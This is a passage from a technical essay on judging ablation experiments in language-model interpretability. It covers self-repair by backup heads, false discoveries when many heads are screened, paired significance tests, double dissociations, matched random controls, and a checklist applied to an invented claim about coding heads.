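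Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components in four models. Of these, 68 responded to the signal, 52 of them as counterweights. The only task was judging statements true or false, and the researchers had chosen components that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "wrong". The experiment shows that counterweights exist, but it can't show that they account for most self-repair elsewhere.

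Removing several parts together can reveal effects that self-repair masks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had found three main heads and eight backups. The right name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57. Removing the three main heads lowers this lead by only 0.28, which could suggest that they hardly matter. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

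To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much the effect of removing a head u grows once a chosen set S is gone:

$$\mathrm{growth}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, given } S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed from the intact model})$$

The measure 𝓔 is the size of the change in the model's predictions. Ranking heads by 𝓔 placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Computing 𝓔 takes about two evaluations per head, so it is practical whenever a single-head search is.

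Self-repair also complicates comparisons between models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed enough heads from each of six Pythia models to take away 0.5 of direct contribution to the correct name's lead. The rest of the network restored all of it in the smallest model (410 million weights), but in the largest (12 billion) the lead stayed 0.38 lower. Heads with equal direct contributions can therefore look dispensable in a small model and essential in a large one. This is a further reason to doubt Bair and colleagues' conclusion that larger losses in larger models show stronger localisation. However, the trend comes from a single name-retrieval task, and nobody has measured it for long answers such as programs.

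If replacing a part with a reasonable substitute causes a large drop in performance, that is evidence that the model depends on the part, but a small drop is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

### The worst of 1,024 harmless heads

Testing many parts on few questions produces false discoveries. Suppose a researcher removes each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B in turn and scores the model on 100 questions. Suppose also that no head matters, but each removal disturbs the model enough to change ten answers, each as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The change in score then has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

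$$\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}$$

A ten-point loss requires all ten changes to be for the worse, which has probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. With 1,024 heads to test, the researcher should expect one harmless head to show a ten-point loss and about ten more to show an eight-point loss. The five largest losses would total at least 40 points in nearly every such search, even if all the heads were harmless.

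Testing the chosen heads on new questions solves most of this problem. On 1,000 new questions, removing a harmless head would change about 100 answers, and the net change in the number correct would have a standard deviation of 10 answers, or one point. A ten-point loss that arose by chance would almost always shrink to within two points of zero, while a real loss would remain. Screening all the heads on 100 questions and retesting the worst 20 on 1,000 new ones takes 122,400 answers, compared with over a million for testing every head on 1,000.

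Some researchers already keep the data they use for selection separate from the data they use for testing. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* chose units with 500 sentence pairs and tested them on 500 others, and Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for selection and kept 2,000 others separate. Bair and colleagues measured the drop in performance on full benchmarks, so luck in the search can't explain a 40-point drop on GSM8K.

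Repeating the whole search shows how much a result depends on chance. Bair and colleagues ran three searches on Llama-3.1-8B, and removing the heads they found lowered the GSM8K score by an average of 40.6 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8. For rhyming in Llama-3.2-3B, the average loss was 20.1 points and the standard deviation was 16.3, so the searches must have found heads of very different importance. Each repetition should use new questions, because if the questions stay the same, removing a given head will tend to change the same answers again, and a false discovery will look stable.

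Agreement between lists is informative because it is very unlikely by chance. Two random selections of five heads from 1,024 share 0.02 heads on average. Bair and colleagues' searches with GSM8K and with Arithmetic shared two.

A paired test makes better use of the questions by comparing the intact and altered models' answers one by one. If b answers go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the test statistic is

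$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

Suppose an intact model answers 800 of 1,000 new questions correctly, and a removal makes 70 of those answers wrong and corrects 30 others. The score falls by four percentage points and z is 4, which is strong evidence of harm. A test that treated the two scores as independent would give a z of only 2.2, because it would ignore that 900 results stayed the same.

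Even a paired test needs a stricter threshold when a researcher runs it many times. Ten spoiled answers and none corrected give p = 0.002, which would be convincing for one head chosen in advance but is unremarkable for the worst of 1,024. If the usual threshold of 0.05 is divided by 1,024, a head would need 16 spoiled answers and none corrected to pass. Shihab and colleagues used Holm's method, a slightly more lenient correction, for 20 comparisons between their edits and random ones, and 18 remained significant.

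The choice of measure can also hide effects. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it doesn't register further harm to a task the model already fails. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* instead used the log-probability of the right answer, which still changed when single heads were removed and accuracy had no room to fall. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used accuracy but included only problems that the intact model solved in 10–90% of attempts, so accuracy could rise or fall.

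### Showing that the damage is specific

A part may pass all these checks without being specific to the capability, because general damage to a model doesn't lower accuracy equally on every test. Suppose the model answers a question correctly whenever the right answer scores higher than the best wrong one. On an easy test, the right answer's lead averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and on a hard test it averages 0.5 with the same standard deviation. If removing the part reduces every lead by 1, accuracy falls from 99.9% to 97.7% on the easy test, but from 69% to 31% on the hard test. The part then looks specific to whatever the hard test measures, even though removing it reduced every lead equally.

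Answer length has a similar effect. If a removal raises the chance of a fatal error from 0.1% to 1% at each step, accuracy on a one-step answer falls from 99.9% to 99%, but accuracy on a 40-step solution falls from 96% to 67%. A removal can therefore appear to harm code or mathematics more than short-answer tasks only because the solutions are longer.

The best defence is a double dissociation, a standard of evidence from the study of brain injuries. It requires a part A whose removal harms task 1 but not task 2, and a part B whose removal does the reverse. An invented example:

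| Model | Programs that work | Summaries rated good |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 60% | 80% |
| Without part A | 25% | 79% |
| Without part B | 59% | 45% |

Together, the results for parts A and B mean that the two tasks depend on at least partly different things. The result for part A alone could be explained by programs being more fragile than summaries, but in that case removing part B should also have harmed the programs more.

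Even when removing different heads ruins different tests, the heads may not carry the capabilities the tests are named after. Removing L1H31 from one Llama model ruined GSM8K but not MMLU. Removing L0H14 from another ruined MMLU but not GSM8K, probably because that head handles lettered answer options. If one model had two such heads, the results would falsely appear to separate mathematics from knowledge. The two tasks therefore need to match in format, answer length and difficulty.

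Few localisation studies have met this standard, though Shihab and colleagues came closer than most. On DROP, editing Q and K did far more damage than editing the MLPs. On BBH and MMLU it did slightly less, but this reversal is too small to be strong evidence.

Random controls test whether removing any similar part would have done as much harm. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) took a transformer trained on gene activity and removed heads that seemed to capture how genes regulate each other. Removing up to 50 of them did no significant harm, but removing random heads did, so the selected heads were evidently less necessary than average. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the selected units lowered performance by 7.9% on average, but mean ablation of random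 units lowered it by 5.8%, so most of the effect seems to have come from disturbing the model at all.

A random control should match the selected parts in everything else that could cause harm. At a minimum, it should have the same number of parts and weights. It should also match their depth, since removing early layers damages nearly every task. *Thought Anchors*, which tested heads that focus on particular earlier sentences, removed as many random heads from each layer as it had removed selected ones. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the three main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the model's predictions. Removing these sets exposed the backups no better than chance, so the backups must respond specifically to the loss of the main heads.

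The number of random control sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If the selected set does more harm than all N control sets, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/(N + 1). Five controls, a common number, can't give a p-value below about 0.17, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

Two further checks test whether the result applies to the capability or only to one benchmark. The intervention should also lower performance on a second dataset for the same capability, as it did on Arithmetic for the heads found with GSM8K. It should also lower performance on a second question format, such as written answers instead of lettered options.

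### A checklist applied to an invented claim

Suppose a team zeroes each head of a 1,024-head model in turn and scores it on 100 of HumanEval's 164 problems. The team then removes the five heads that did the most damage. On the full benchmark, the score falls from 62% to 30%, while MMLU falls only from 66% to 65%. The team announces that the model's coding ability is in these five heads. A reader could check the claim in this order:

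1. What kind of experiment is it? The team removed parts, which tests whether the model needs them. A large weight change or a successful edit would not have shown even that.
2. Does the damage appear on questions that the search didn't use? On the other 64 problems, the model solves 40 with the heads and 30 without them, having lost 14 and gained 4. That is a drop of 16 points (p = 0.03), compared with 43 points on the 100 problems used in the search. The effect is probably real but much smaller than announced.
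3. Does another replacement value give the same result? With mean ablation, the drop on the 64 problems is 14 points, so zeroing was not the main cause.
4. Do matched random heads do less harm? The worst of 19 random sets from the same layers costs 6 points. The choice of heads matters.
5. Do tasks with equally long and exact answers survive, and does removing some other part have the reverse effect? GSM8K falls by 15 points, and the team has found no heads that harm mathematics but spare code. MMLU couldn't have revealed this, because the team scored it by the likelihood of a single letter.
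6. Does the damage extend to a second dataset and a second format? MBPP falls by 12 points, but the model is as good as before at choosing what a short program will print. It seems to have lost some of its ability to write code but little of its ability to read it.
7. Has the team tested the parts it considers unimportant? It removed the other heads only one at a time, so self-repair may have hidden their importance, and it never tested the MLP blocks. It can't say that the ability is in these five heads and nowhere else.

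The evidence supports the narrower claim that removing these five heads lowers the model's score by about 15 points on tasks that require long, exact answers, including writing code.
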